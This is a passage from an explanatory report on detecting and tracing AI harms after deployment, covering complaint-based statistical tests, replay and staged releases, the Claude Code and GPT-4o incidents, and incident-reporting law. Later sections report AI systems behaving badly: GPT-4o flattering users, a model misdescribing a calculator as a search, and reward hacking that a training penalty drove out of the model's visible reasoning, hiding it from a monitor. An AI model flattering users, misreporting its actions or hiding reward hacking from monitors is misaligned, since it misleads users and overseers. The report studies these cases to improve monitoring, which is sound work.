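The ratio can also change when the harm doesn't. If 200 of drug X's other reports were about nausea and patients stopped reporting it, the PRR would double to 6 with the same 12 liver injuries. If every side effect of drug X became twice as common, however, the PRR would stay at 3. If news coverage prompted 2,000 reports of liver injury from some other drug, the comparison share would rise to 2.9% and drug X's PRR would fall to about 1, which would hide the signal. Cutroneo and colleagues call this last problem masking.

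They also cite studies that found only weak to moderate correlations between such ratios and risks measured in other ways. They recommend using the ratios as a first screen, before someone with clinical knowledge reads the reports.

### Common problems are hard to detect this way

Suppose instead that the 2,000 extra harmful conversations involve the housing supplement, which already accounts for 6,000 of the 10,000. Its share of complaints rises from 60% to 67%, a ratio of 1.1. The office would need many months of complaints to distinguish that increase from chance, although claimants lose just as much as in the deadline example.

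The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attack, but heart attacks are common, and doctors had little reason to blame a pill when an older patient with arthritis had one. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) compared when health records and doctors' and patients' reports could have revealed the problem. European health records showed a strong association in the third quarter of 2000. Reports to the World Health Organization's database crossed the usual threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug.

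That database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks linked to rofecoxib. About 93% of those heart attacks happened before the drug was withdrawn, but people reported them afterwards. Publicity about the drug, and perhaps lawsuits, had changed what people reported.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) analysed British records more carefully. It compared patients' use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use at earlier times, and found that two years of data would have been enough to detect the risk. In both studies, however, the researchers already knew what to look for. Earlier detection also might not have led to earlier action. A trial had already shown more heart attacks among patients taking the drug in 2000, but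 people dismissed the result by assuming that the comparison drug protected the heart.

An underpaid benefit, like a heart attack but unlike a rare liver disease, has many ordinary causes. For such problems, a deployer should rely more on audits and outcome records than on complaints.

### How an average hides a harmed group

Suppose a group that accounts for 2% of the benefits assistant's users, and 2% of its conversations, sees its harm rate triple from 1.0% to 3.0%, while everyone else's stays at 1.0%. The overall rate becomes:

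**0.98 × 1.0% + 0.02 × 3.0% = 1.04%**

The group now has 600 harmful conversations a week instead of 200. The office would have to read about 990,000 conversations in each period, nearly everything the assistant produces in a week, to detect the change in the overall rate with the usual 80% power. If it sampled only from the affected group, it would need about 765 in each period.

The office may already have the evidence, since a general audit of 42,600 conversations contains about 850 from this group. Calculating the group's rate separately would probably show the increase, but it is hard to know which group to check.

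Sorting complaints by standard categories such as age and sex may miss some harmed groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to search for groups of patients on whom medical AI performed unusually badly. The search found large, statistically significant disparities, and some of the affected groups didn't match any clinical, demographic or technical factor in the data.

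Complaints offer another way to find the group. If its members are as likely to report a harm as anyone else, they will send 5.8% of the complaints (600 / 10,400), although they are 2% of users.

### Testing every group as complaints arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. List the groups to monitor. They can overlap, and they needn't be demographic. A vaccine regulator could include everyone who received a particular batch.
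2. Work out each group's expected share of reports from its exposure. A group with 2% of users should send about 2% of reports.
3. Choose a factor, β, by which a group's share must exceed the expected share to cause concern.
4. Update each group's evidence whenever a report arrives.
5. Flag a group when its evidence passes a limit, which is higher when there are more groups.

For each group, the test compares two hypotheses:

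- **Null:** share of reports ≤ β × share of users
- **Alternative:** share of reports > β × share of users

The version that Dai and colleagues favour works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether the next report will come from the group. With *e* as the group's expected share and *x* equal to 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, each report multiplies the gambler's money by:

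**1 + λ(x − βe)**

Here λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1, which the method adjusts based on earlier reports. For the 2% group with β = 1.5, βe is 3%. If λ is 0.95, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.92, and any other report reduces it by about 3%.

If the group's true share is 3% or less, these bets don't make money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the gambler's money *ever* reaching 500 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 500. If the office monitors 50 groups and flags any group whose gambler reaches $500, the chance of even one false flag is at most 50 × 1/500, or 10%. That holds however long the office runs the test and however often it checks the results.

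Dai and colleagues also prove that if a group's true share is above the limit, the test will eventually flag a group. This takes longer when the excess is small. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test tends to find the larger one first.

Even with the best possible bets, the test would need about 600 reports to flag the 2% group, which is nearly seven months of complaints to the benefits office. If the office were monitoring only that group, the test would need about 220 reports. Testing many groups can therefore more than double the wait for a small group, although Dai and colleagues describe the penalty as modest, and it was in their vaccine data.

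### From complaints to harm

The guarantee against false alarms covers only who sends the reports. To conclude anything about harm, the office also has to make an assumption about how willing each group is to report:

**relative harm = over-representation in reports / relative willingness to report**

A group's relative harm is its harm rate divided by the average for all users. Its willingness is its number of reports per harm, also divided by the average. In an example from Dai and colleagues, no group's willingness is more than 1.25. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, its relative harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

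They also derive a minimum for the harm rate itself:

**harm rate ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)**

T and F are the rates at which harmed and unharmed members of the group report, each divided by the average rate among all users. The formula requires T to be larger than F. In the benefits example, one in 500 harmful conversations leads to a complaint, compared with about one in 48,000 of all conversations, so T is about 96. If unharmed members never complain, F is 0, and flagging a group at β = 1.5 implies a harm rate of at least 1.5 / 96, or about 1.6%. But if unharmed members complain at 1.5 times the average rate, the minimum is zero, and all of the group's complaints could be mistaken.

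### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of any false flag. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

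This is good evidence that the test can work quickly when one group stands out. The task was easier than real monitoring, though, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. They also had to combine separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine.

The second test used 2019 data on American mortgage applications to three large lenders. The harm was a refusal to an applicant with a healthy level of debt, and there were 115 groups by age, sex and race. No actual complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. These are the betting test's averages:

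| Who is most likely to complain | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | Relative harm in flagged group | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | Relative harm in flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy debt | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with heavy debt | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The first group flagged usually had a raised rate of harm, even when most complaints came from people outside the study's definition of harm. Higher values of β flagged worse-affected groups but took far longer. In the slowest case, one run in 100 flagged no group within 40,000 reports.

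A quicker test, whose false-alarm guarantee is only approximate, did worse in one setting, where β = 1.6 and complaints came mostly from people with heavy debt. The groups it flagged first had an average relative harm of only 1.05, so a deployer using it could spend months investigating a group that the system treats much like everyone else.

### Designing a system to collect reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes building such systems for AI more generally, each with an administrator who combines the reports over time and acts on certain results. It contrasts the US vaccine database, which exists to find patterns across reports, with the complaint system of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which emphasizes settling individual cases. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which has to respond.

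Social media users sometimes pool complaints without meaning to. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples, the posts spread, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But those examples were funny or alarming enough to share, unlike a mistake about a housing supplement.

The first design choice is who runs the system. A provider can see the logs and fix the fault, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside group can bring public or legal pressure, but usually lacks usage data and long-term funding. A deployer, such as a hospital using another company's AI, is in between and may hear the most complaints. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service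 provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

The administrator also has to decide who may report and what a report contains. If only users can report, a woman whose partner has come to believe a chatbot's flattery can't report this. A form that covers only one bad answer won't capture a problem that developed over weeks. Asking for age, language or postcode helps find harmed groups, but it reduces privacy and may put people off reporting.

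A hospital system in California has tried something similar with AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments that doctors had sent through the scribe app. Across 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors, 55 doctors sent 467 comments. Software grouped the comments by topic, and the team removed 77 that weren't about safety. Of the rest, 18.5% were about wrong drug names, doses or instructions.

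Another 17.2% concerned sleep medicine. These comments seem to have come mainly from one sleep specialist who commented a lot, so they don't necessarily mean that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. One doctor sent 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. Counting each doctor once per problem would reduce the influence of frequent commenters, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the 415 doctors who sent nothing, who may have been satisfied or may have corrected the notes without telling anyone.

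The software also had trouble with complaints that fitted no obvious pattern. On its first pass it labelled 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although some clearly described safety problems. A deployer that automates this step should have someone read the comments the software discards.

### When some groups complain less

The main weakness of all these methods is that groups differ in how readily they complain. In New York, *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) found that once a problem such as a damaged tree had occurred, residents were more likely to report it in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared heating and hot water complaints from New York buildings in similar physical condition and found that income, household type and language affected who complained.

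Beliefs also affect reporting. In *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States*, Asch, Luo and Chen (2024) examined 620,456 reports. A 10% increase in a state's Republican vote was associated with 5% higher odds that someone would report a side effect and 25% higher odds that they would report a severe one. The data can't show each person's motives, but the vaccine itself seems unlikely to be more dangerous in Republican states.

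For the group with 2% of the benefits assistant's users, differences in willingness could hide a tripling of harm or imitate one:

| | Group's harm rate | Complaints per harmful conversation | Group's complaints per week | Group's share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group is like everyone else | 1.0% | 1 in 500 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Harm triples | 3.0% | 1 in 500 | 1.2 | 5.8% |
| Harm triples, but group complains a third as readily | 3.0% | 1 in 1,500 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
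| Group complains three times as readily | 1.0% | 3 in 500 | 1.2 | 5.8% |

No analysis of the complaint counts alone could separate the second row from the fourth, or the first from the third.

Dai and colleagues address differences in willingness to report by stating how large they might be and raising β to allow for them. If the assumption is right, this helps avoid wrongly flagging groups that complain a lot. In their mortgage simulation where people with heavy debt complained most, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, so flagging it even at β = 1.8 would not have proved that it suffered extra harm. Raising β makes a group that underreports harm even less likely to be flagged.

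Comparing a group's share of complaints with its past share can help. If the group has always complained a third as readily as others, its share rose from about 0.7% to 2.0% when its harm rate tripled. This comparison would miss harm present since launch, and a news story could change the group's willingness to complain at any time.

The office could also look at complaints that have nothing to do with the assistant, such as those about lost post. This borrows an idea from Schuemie and colleagues, who measured bias using outcomes that a vaccine couldn't have caused. If a group sends 2% of the complaints about lost post but 6% of those about the assistant, a general willingness to complain probably doesn't explain the difference.

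### Organised complaints

A few people working together can distort a small pool of complaints. With the bets described earlier, ten reports in a row from the 2% group would turn $1 into more than $500 and trigger a flag. The false-alarm guarantee wouldn't apply, because it requires independent reports.

The *Aggregated Individual Reporting* paper acknowledges this risk and mentions review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile ratings. It argues that such problems are reasons to design reporting systems carefully, not to avoid building them, and that only real systems will show how people behave. It also suggests collecting information beyond the reports, for example by verifying some of them.

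The benefits office can do this more easily than a public database, because it can count each claimant once and require each complaint to refer to a real conversation. But it shouldn't dismiss complaints just because someone organised them. If a tenants' association helps 30 underpaid members to complain, the losses are real, even though the number of complaints no longer shows how common they are.

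### Checking on people who don't complain

Verifying complaints can't reveal harm to people who never complain. To find that harm, the office has to choose people at random from groups that send few or no complaints and check what happened to them. Neither of the two papers on pooled reports describes such a programme, although the scribe study recommends collecting more data to supplement doctors' comments.

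Detecting a tripling of harm in one group with a random check requires reading 765 conversations, which takes about 38 hours at three minutes each, whereas the complaints test could take seven months. Checking a sample of that size from each of the 50 groups would take about 38,000 readings, fewer than the 42,600 needed to detect the overall rise from 1.0% to 1.2%. One or two groups would probably appear to have got worse by chance, so the office should check any worrying result on a fresh sample.

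The results would also show how willing each group is to complain. If an audit implies that a group had 15,600 harmful conversations in six months and its members sent ten complaints, they reported about one in 1,500. That estimate is rough because it depends on so few complaints, but it is better than assuming every group complains at the same rate.

Caseworkers would have to contact claimants to find harms that don't show in the conversation. Claimants who don't complain may not answer a letter either, especially if they don't read its language well or distrust the office that sent it. The office could phone them in their own language or work through a local advice centre, and offer to correct any underpayment it finds.

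## Tracing a rise in harm to its cause

Suppose the benefits office's CUSUM signals ten days after the update. Graders are finding more harmful conversations, but the chart can't show why. The update is the obvious suspect, though several other things could have produced the same signal:

| Possible cause | How it might arise at the benefits office | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt change | A new instruction to be brief makes the assistant leave out exceptions | Compare conversations handled by the old and new versions |
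| Software fault | One server loads last year's rent limits | Compare error rates by server, app version and length of session |
| Different users or questions | A rent increase brings more housing questions | Compare error rates within each topic |
| Changed grader | The provider updates the model that grades conversations | Regrade old conversations that people have already labelled |
| Outside event | The government changes a benefit rate and the assistant keeps quoting the old one | Compare the errors with the dates of rule changes |

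More than one of these may be true at once. Timing helps less when changes are frequent, because if an office changes something every week, every rise in harm will begin within seven days of a change.

Rates also change a lot while the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 models behind ChatGPT. Measured by the median across categories, rates varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although the largest shifts came with new models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

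A software fault can make an unchanged model behave worse. The technology news site InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping faults in Anthropic's systems in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of several models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' reports didn't point to any single cause. A deployer using Claude could have seen its harm rate rise even though the model version hadn't changed.

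### Replaying old conversations

To test whether the new version caused the rise in harm, the office can give both versions the same old conversations and have one grader mark all the replies in a single batch. A difference between the versions then can't be due to a new mix of users or questions, or to a change of grader, though the grader may still detect one version's mistakes more easily than the other's.

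OpenAI uses replay to forecast how a model will behave before releasing it:

1. Staff draw random user messages from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Automated graders look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones.
4. After the release, the same graders check real conversations to see how good the forecasts were.

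OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Replay was much weaker on small changes. When GPT-5.4 came out, nine kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and for six of them replay did no better than assuming no change.

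The benefits update raised harm by only 20%, so comparing a replay with real traffic would be too crude. The office should replay both versions under identical conditions, because many flaws in the replay will then affect both alike.

This also reduces the reading. Say that both versions go wrong on 0.8% of the replayed conversations, only the old version on another 0.2%, and only the new version on another 0.4%. The totals are 1.0% and 1.2%. The sample size depends mainly on the 0.6% of conversations where the versions differ:

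**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.006 − 0.002²) / 0.002² ≈ 11,800**

Graders would read two replies for each conversation, or about 23,500 in all, compared with 85,200 conversations for two separate samples.

Replay can fail badly when the test conditions differ from the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. It often didn't, so most of the large errors came from the replay set-up and not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

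The benefits office can isolate the effect of changed questions similarly, by running one version of the assistant on both May's and June's questions. It would also need to recreate the conditions the assistant ran under. For example, if the assistant looks up benefit rates in a database, a replay of a May conversation should use May's rates, or graders will mark correct answers as wrong. The office must also keep the old version, with its prompt and settings, which may be impossible once the provider retires the model.

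### Staged releases and holdouts

A replay that stops at the next reply can't show how claimants respond, for example whether they notice a mistake and ask again. The office can learn this only by having real claimants use both versions at the same time. In a staged release, a computer randomly assigns some users, say 10%, to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. Both groups experience the same rent increases and news stories, so the update is the likely cause of any difference too large to be explained by chance.

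The office should keep each claimant on the same version throughout. If it assigned a version to each conversation instead, a claimant might get the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which had led her to claim the wrong amount.

The comparison still requires grading about 42,600 conversations from each group, which takes about six weeks at 2,000 a day across both groups. But with only 10% of claimants on the new version, the update costs claimants an extra $3,000 a week instead of $30,000, or about $18,000 over the test. Releasing it to everyone and waiting ten days for the CUSUM would cost them more than $40,000, and the office would still have to find the cause.

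A gradual release without random assignment limits the damage but gives much weaker evidence of what caused it. For example, if the office started with volunteers, they might ask easier questions than everyone else.

If everyone already has the update, the office can return a randomly chosen half of its claimants to the old version and compare the two halves. This would be hard to justify if there were already strong evidence of serious harm, because the claimants still on the update would keep losing money for the sake of the experiment.

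A long-term holdout is a random group, perhaps 5% of users, that stays on an old version for months after everyone else has been updated. It can reveal slow harms and the combined effect of many small updates. Suppose the office ships ten updates that each add 0.02 percentage points to the harm rate. Detecting any one of them would take about 3.9 million graded conversations in each group, so all ten would probably go undetected. Together they add 0.2 points, which a comparison of the holdout with everyone else would detect with 42,600 graded conversations from each group.

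People in the holdout miss real improvements. The office can't leave them with last year's benefit rates or a known error, so it would have to correct both versions and hold back only the other changes. If more people stop using one version than the other, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

### When nobody assigned users at random

Suppose the office gave an update to its northern branches but not its southern ones, in the same month that the government made the rules more complicated everywhere. Random samples of conversations show these harm rates:

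| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (updated) | 1.0% | 1.3% | +0.3 points |
| South (not updated) | 0.8% | 0.9% | +0.1 points |

Comparing the north before and after gives 0.3 points, which includes the effect of the new rules. Comparing north with south afterwards gives 0.4 points, which includes the gap of 0.2 that already existed. A difference-in-differences estimate avoids both problems by subtracting the south's change from the north's:

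**effect of the update = (1.3 − 1.0) − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2 percentage points**

If the north has 500,000 conversations a week, the update harms people in 1,000 more of them, at a cost of about $15,000.

The estimate assumes that without the update, the north's rate would have risen by 0.1 points, as the south's did. Nobody can observe that, but the office can check whether the two regions' rates moved together in earlier months. If they often drifted 0.2 points apart without any update, the result is weak evidence that the update caused the rise. The estimate also depends on whether the expected rise is measured in points or as a proportion. The south's rate rose by an eighth, and if the north's would also have risen by an eighth, to 1.125%, the update added only 0.175 points.

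Random variation affects all four rates, so an 80% chance of detecting this effect requires about 77,600 graded conversations for each rate, or 310,000 altogether, more than three times as many as with random assignment. But the subtraction removes some grading errors. If a new grader wrongly flags an extra 0.2% of harmless conversations in both regions, the extra flags cancel out almost exactly, unless the office introduced the grader in the north first.

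### Removing one change at a time

Even a perfect experiment may show only that the update as a whole did harm, because updates often bundle several changes. Reverting them all would also undo the good ones. To find the harmful change, engineers can run an ablation, in which they remove one change, replay the same conversations and see whether the harm goes away.

The results can be misleading when changes interact. Suppose one new instruction limits the assistant to short answers, and another limits it to one question per claimant. With either instruction alone, the harm rate stays at 1.0%, but with both it rises to 1.2%. Removing either one cuts the rate by 0.2 points, so their separate effects seem to add up to 0.4 points, twice the real rise. Testing each instruction alone before the release would have shown no increase. Engineers can test every combination, but three changes have 8 combinations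 and ten have 1,024.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes:

| Change | Released | Fixed or reversed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
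| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools |
| New prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Someone who kept the default setting in mid-March got less reasoning. Someone who returned to an idle session in early April could find that the assistant forgot things. For almost two weeks, some people could get both problems, but none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems.

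Anthropic had deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the reasoning effort. Claude Code had sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. After complaints, Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision when more of them objected. The tests had found the loss in quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

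The second change contained a bug. Anthropic wanted to make sessions that had been idle for over an hour cheaper to resume, by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff use. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, including a display change that suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

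The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

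A drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, but engineers who try many lines on many tests will see some drops by chance. The 3% drop also doesn't measure how much worse the tool became for users. Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction combined with other prompt changes, and it doesn't estimate how much each of the three changes contributed to the overall decline.

Outsiders could see that something had changed but couldn't tell what it was. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit Anthropic's explanation but would fit others too. Another user got better results with a workaround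 for five kinds of failure, which InfoQ takes as confirmation that the length limits were harmful. Because the workaround addressed all five at once, its success is weak evidence about the length limits in particular.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run broad tests on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of each line. Any change that might make Claude less capable would go through a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release. Anthropic also planned to let its automated code reviewer see more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 could spot the session bug with that access and Opus 4.6 could not.

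Engineers could still miss a fault like the session bug during a gradual release. Suppose 5% of sessions go idle for over an hour, and a bug doubles the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, and detecting that takes about 57,700 sessions in each group. Detecting the rise among idle sessions alone takes about 200 idle sessions in each group. When engineers change how a system handles a particular situation, they should measure that situation separately.

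Users' reports did not reliably show how large the decline was, but Anthropic says users' feedback and reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT so agreeable, it ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users try different versions. The results favoured the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's other pre-release tests also generally looked good, but that none of them specifically tracked sycophancy.

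Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. But users in the A/B test had preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

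OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no tests that remove individual changes to measure how much each mattered.

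The A/B test may have correctly shown that users liked the update, but it didn't measure the harm, and random assignment can't make up for that. If the benefits office compared two versions by thumbs-up ratings and return visits, a version that gave wrong advice more confidently could score higher on both. Claimants might like the confidence, and some would come back because the first answer hadn't solved their problem. To detect the harm, the office would need to grade the advice given to both groups.

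It's harder to decide what to do when testers are uneasy but have no measurement to support their concern. Turning the concern into something graders can count is better than blocking every update that makes someone uneasy, which would hold back many good ones. If the old version flattered users in 5% of conversations and the new one in 15%, grading about 140 conversations from each group in the A/B test would probably have been enough to detect the difference. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and be willing to block a release over testers' concerns, even when A/B results looked good.

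Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, but that the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing the April version with the March one could show only how much sycophancy the April update had added. A holdout on a version from before March might have revealed the rise across both updates.

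### When training spoils an indicator

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the GPT-4o update and to help judge it. Training had partly optimized for high ratings, so they weren't independent evidence that the update was good for users.

Penalising a warning sign can spoil it in a similar way. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Models often discuss such shortcuts in their written reasoning, where a monitor can catch them. Google analysed a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. Over the course of the run:

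- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start (888 open and 112 silent), there were 1,260 at the end (about 801 open and 459 silent). A monitor that counted only open hacks would have shown a 10% fall, even though the total rose and silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

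In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them in the other run, although this was a single small run that did not produce a released model.

A deployer can make the same mistake without training a model. Suppose the benefits office finds wrong answers by searching for phrases such as "I'm not certain", then rewrites the prompt to discourage those phrases. The assistant may give just as many wrong answers, but the office can no longer find them with that search.

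Choosing between prompts can also make an indicator too optimistic. If the office tries 20 prompts that all have a true harm rate of 1.0%, and grades 14,000 conversations for each, the best one will appear to have a rate of about 0.84% by luck. With an automated grader, the best-scoring prompt may also be the one whose mistakes the grader is worst at recognising. The office should have people grade that prompt again on fresh conversations, and keep the labels from its regular audits away from anyone tuning the assistant.

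## Reporting thresholds for harms that never become an incident

Suppose the benefits office confirms that the update is harming 2,000 more claimants a week. The AI incident laws of the European Union, California and New York probably wouldn't require anyone to report the harm, because they focus on severe events.

### Running the benefits assistant through three laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, whose uses could seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, to report serious incidents to a national regulator. The duty can pass to a deployer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that under draft official guidance, this happens if the provider doesn't answer the deployer within 24 hours.

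California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. They must report "critical safety incidents". The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues set out the wording of these laws, which would apply to the benefits assistant roughly as follows:

| Law | What counts | Would the $15 errors count? |
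|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3(49)(a) | Death or serious harm to a person's health | No |
| EU, Article 3(49)(b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU, Article 3(49)(c) | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the errors fall mainly on one group |
| EU, Article 3(49)(d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not, because each loss is small |
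| SB 53 and RAISE | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control of it, that causes death or injury | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | No |

Gomez and colleagues put California's threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. At $180,000 a week, the assistant's losses would take about 107 years to reach $1 billion, and they still wouldn't come from a single incident.

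Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that the AI Act creates no duty to report incidents that aren't serious. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or there is a "widespread infringement".

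Article 73 mentions widespread infringements only when it sets the two-day deadline, so it probably doesn't create a separate duty to report them, even though they sound a lot like diffuse harm. One version of the definition covers unlawful conduct by the same operator that harms the "collective interests of individuals" in at least three EU countries at once. A benefits office that serves one country wouldn't meet that test.

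The assistant may not be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk "certain" uses of AI that give access to essential public services. An assistant that works out whether someone is eligible for a benefit is more likely to be high-risk than one that only explains the rules.

### When a small loss breaches a fundamental right

Of the four EU categories, only the fundamental-rights category doesn't require a serious outcome, so a $15 loss could in principle count. Wrong advice that affects all claimants equally isn't obviously a breach of anyone's rights, but errors that fall mostly on disabled claimants or an ethnic minority may amount to unlawful discrimination.

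A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of serious incidents. In financial services, the AI Act requires firms to report only fundamental-rights incidents separately. If a lender's model penalises certain postcodes, the duty to report separately would therefore depend largely on whether those postcodes correlate closely with ethnicity or another protected characteristic.

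Gomez and colleagues doubt that this category can work as a trigger in practice. Somebody would first have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach each one, and identify signs of a breach that a developer could see in its data. A single conversation rarely shows discrimination, so the provider would have to compare error rates between groups, which Article 73 doesn't require. Since the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of a breach, a provider that never makes the comparison may never have to report.

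### The separate duty to keep monitoring

Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring even when no incident has occurred. According to Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring*, providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. Some of that data comes from deployers.

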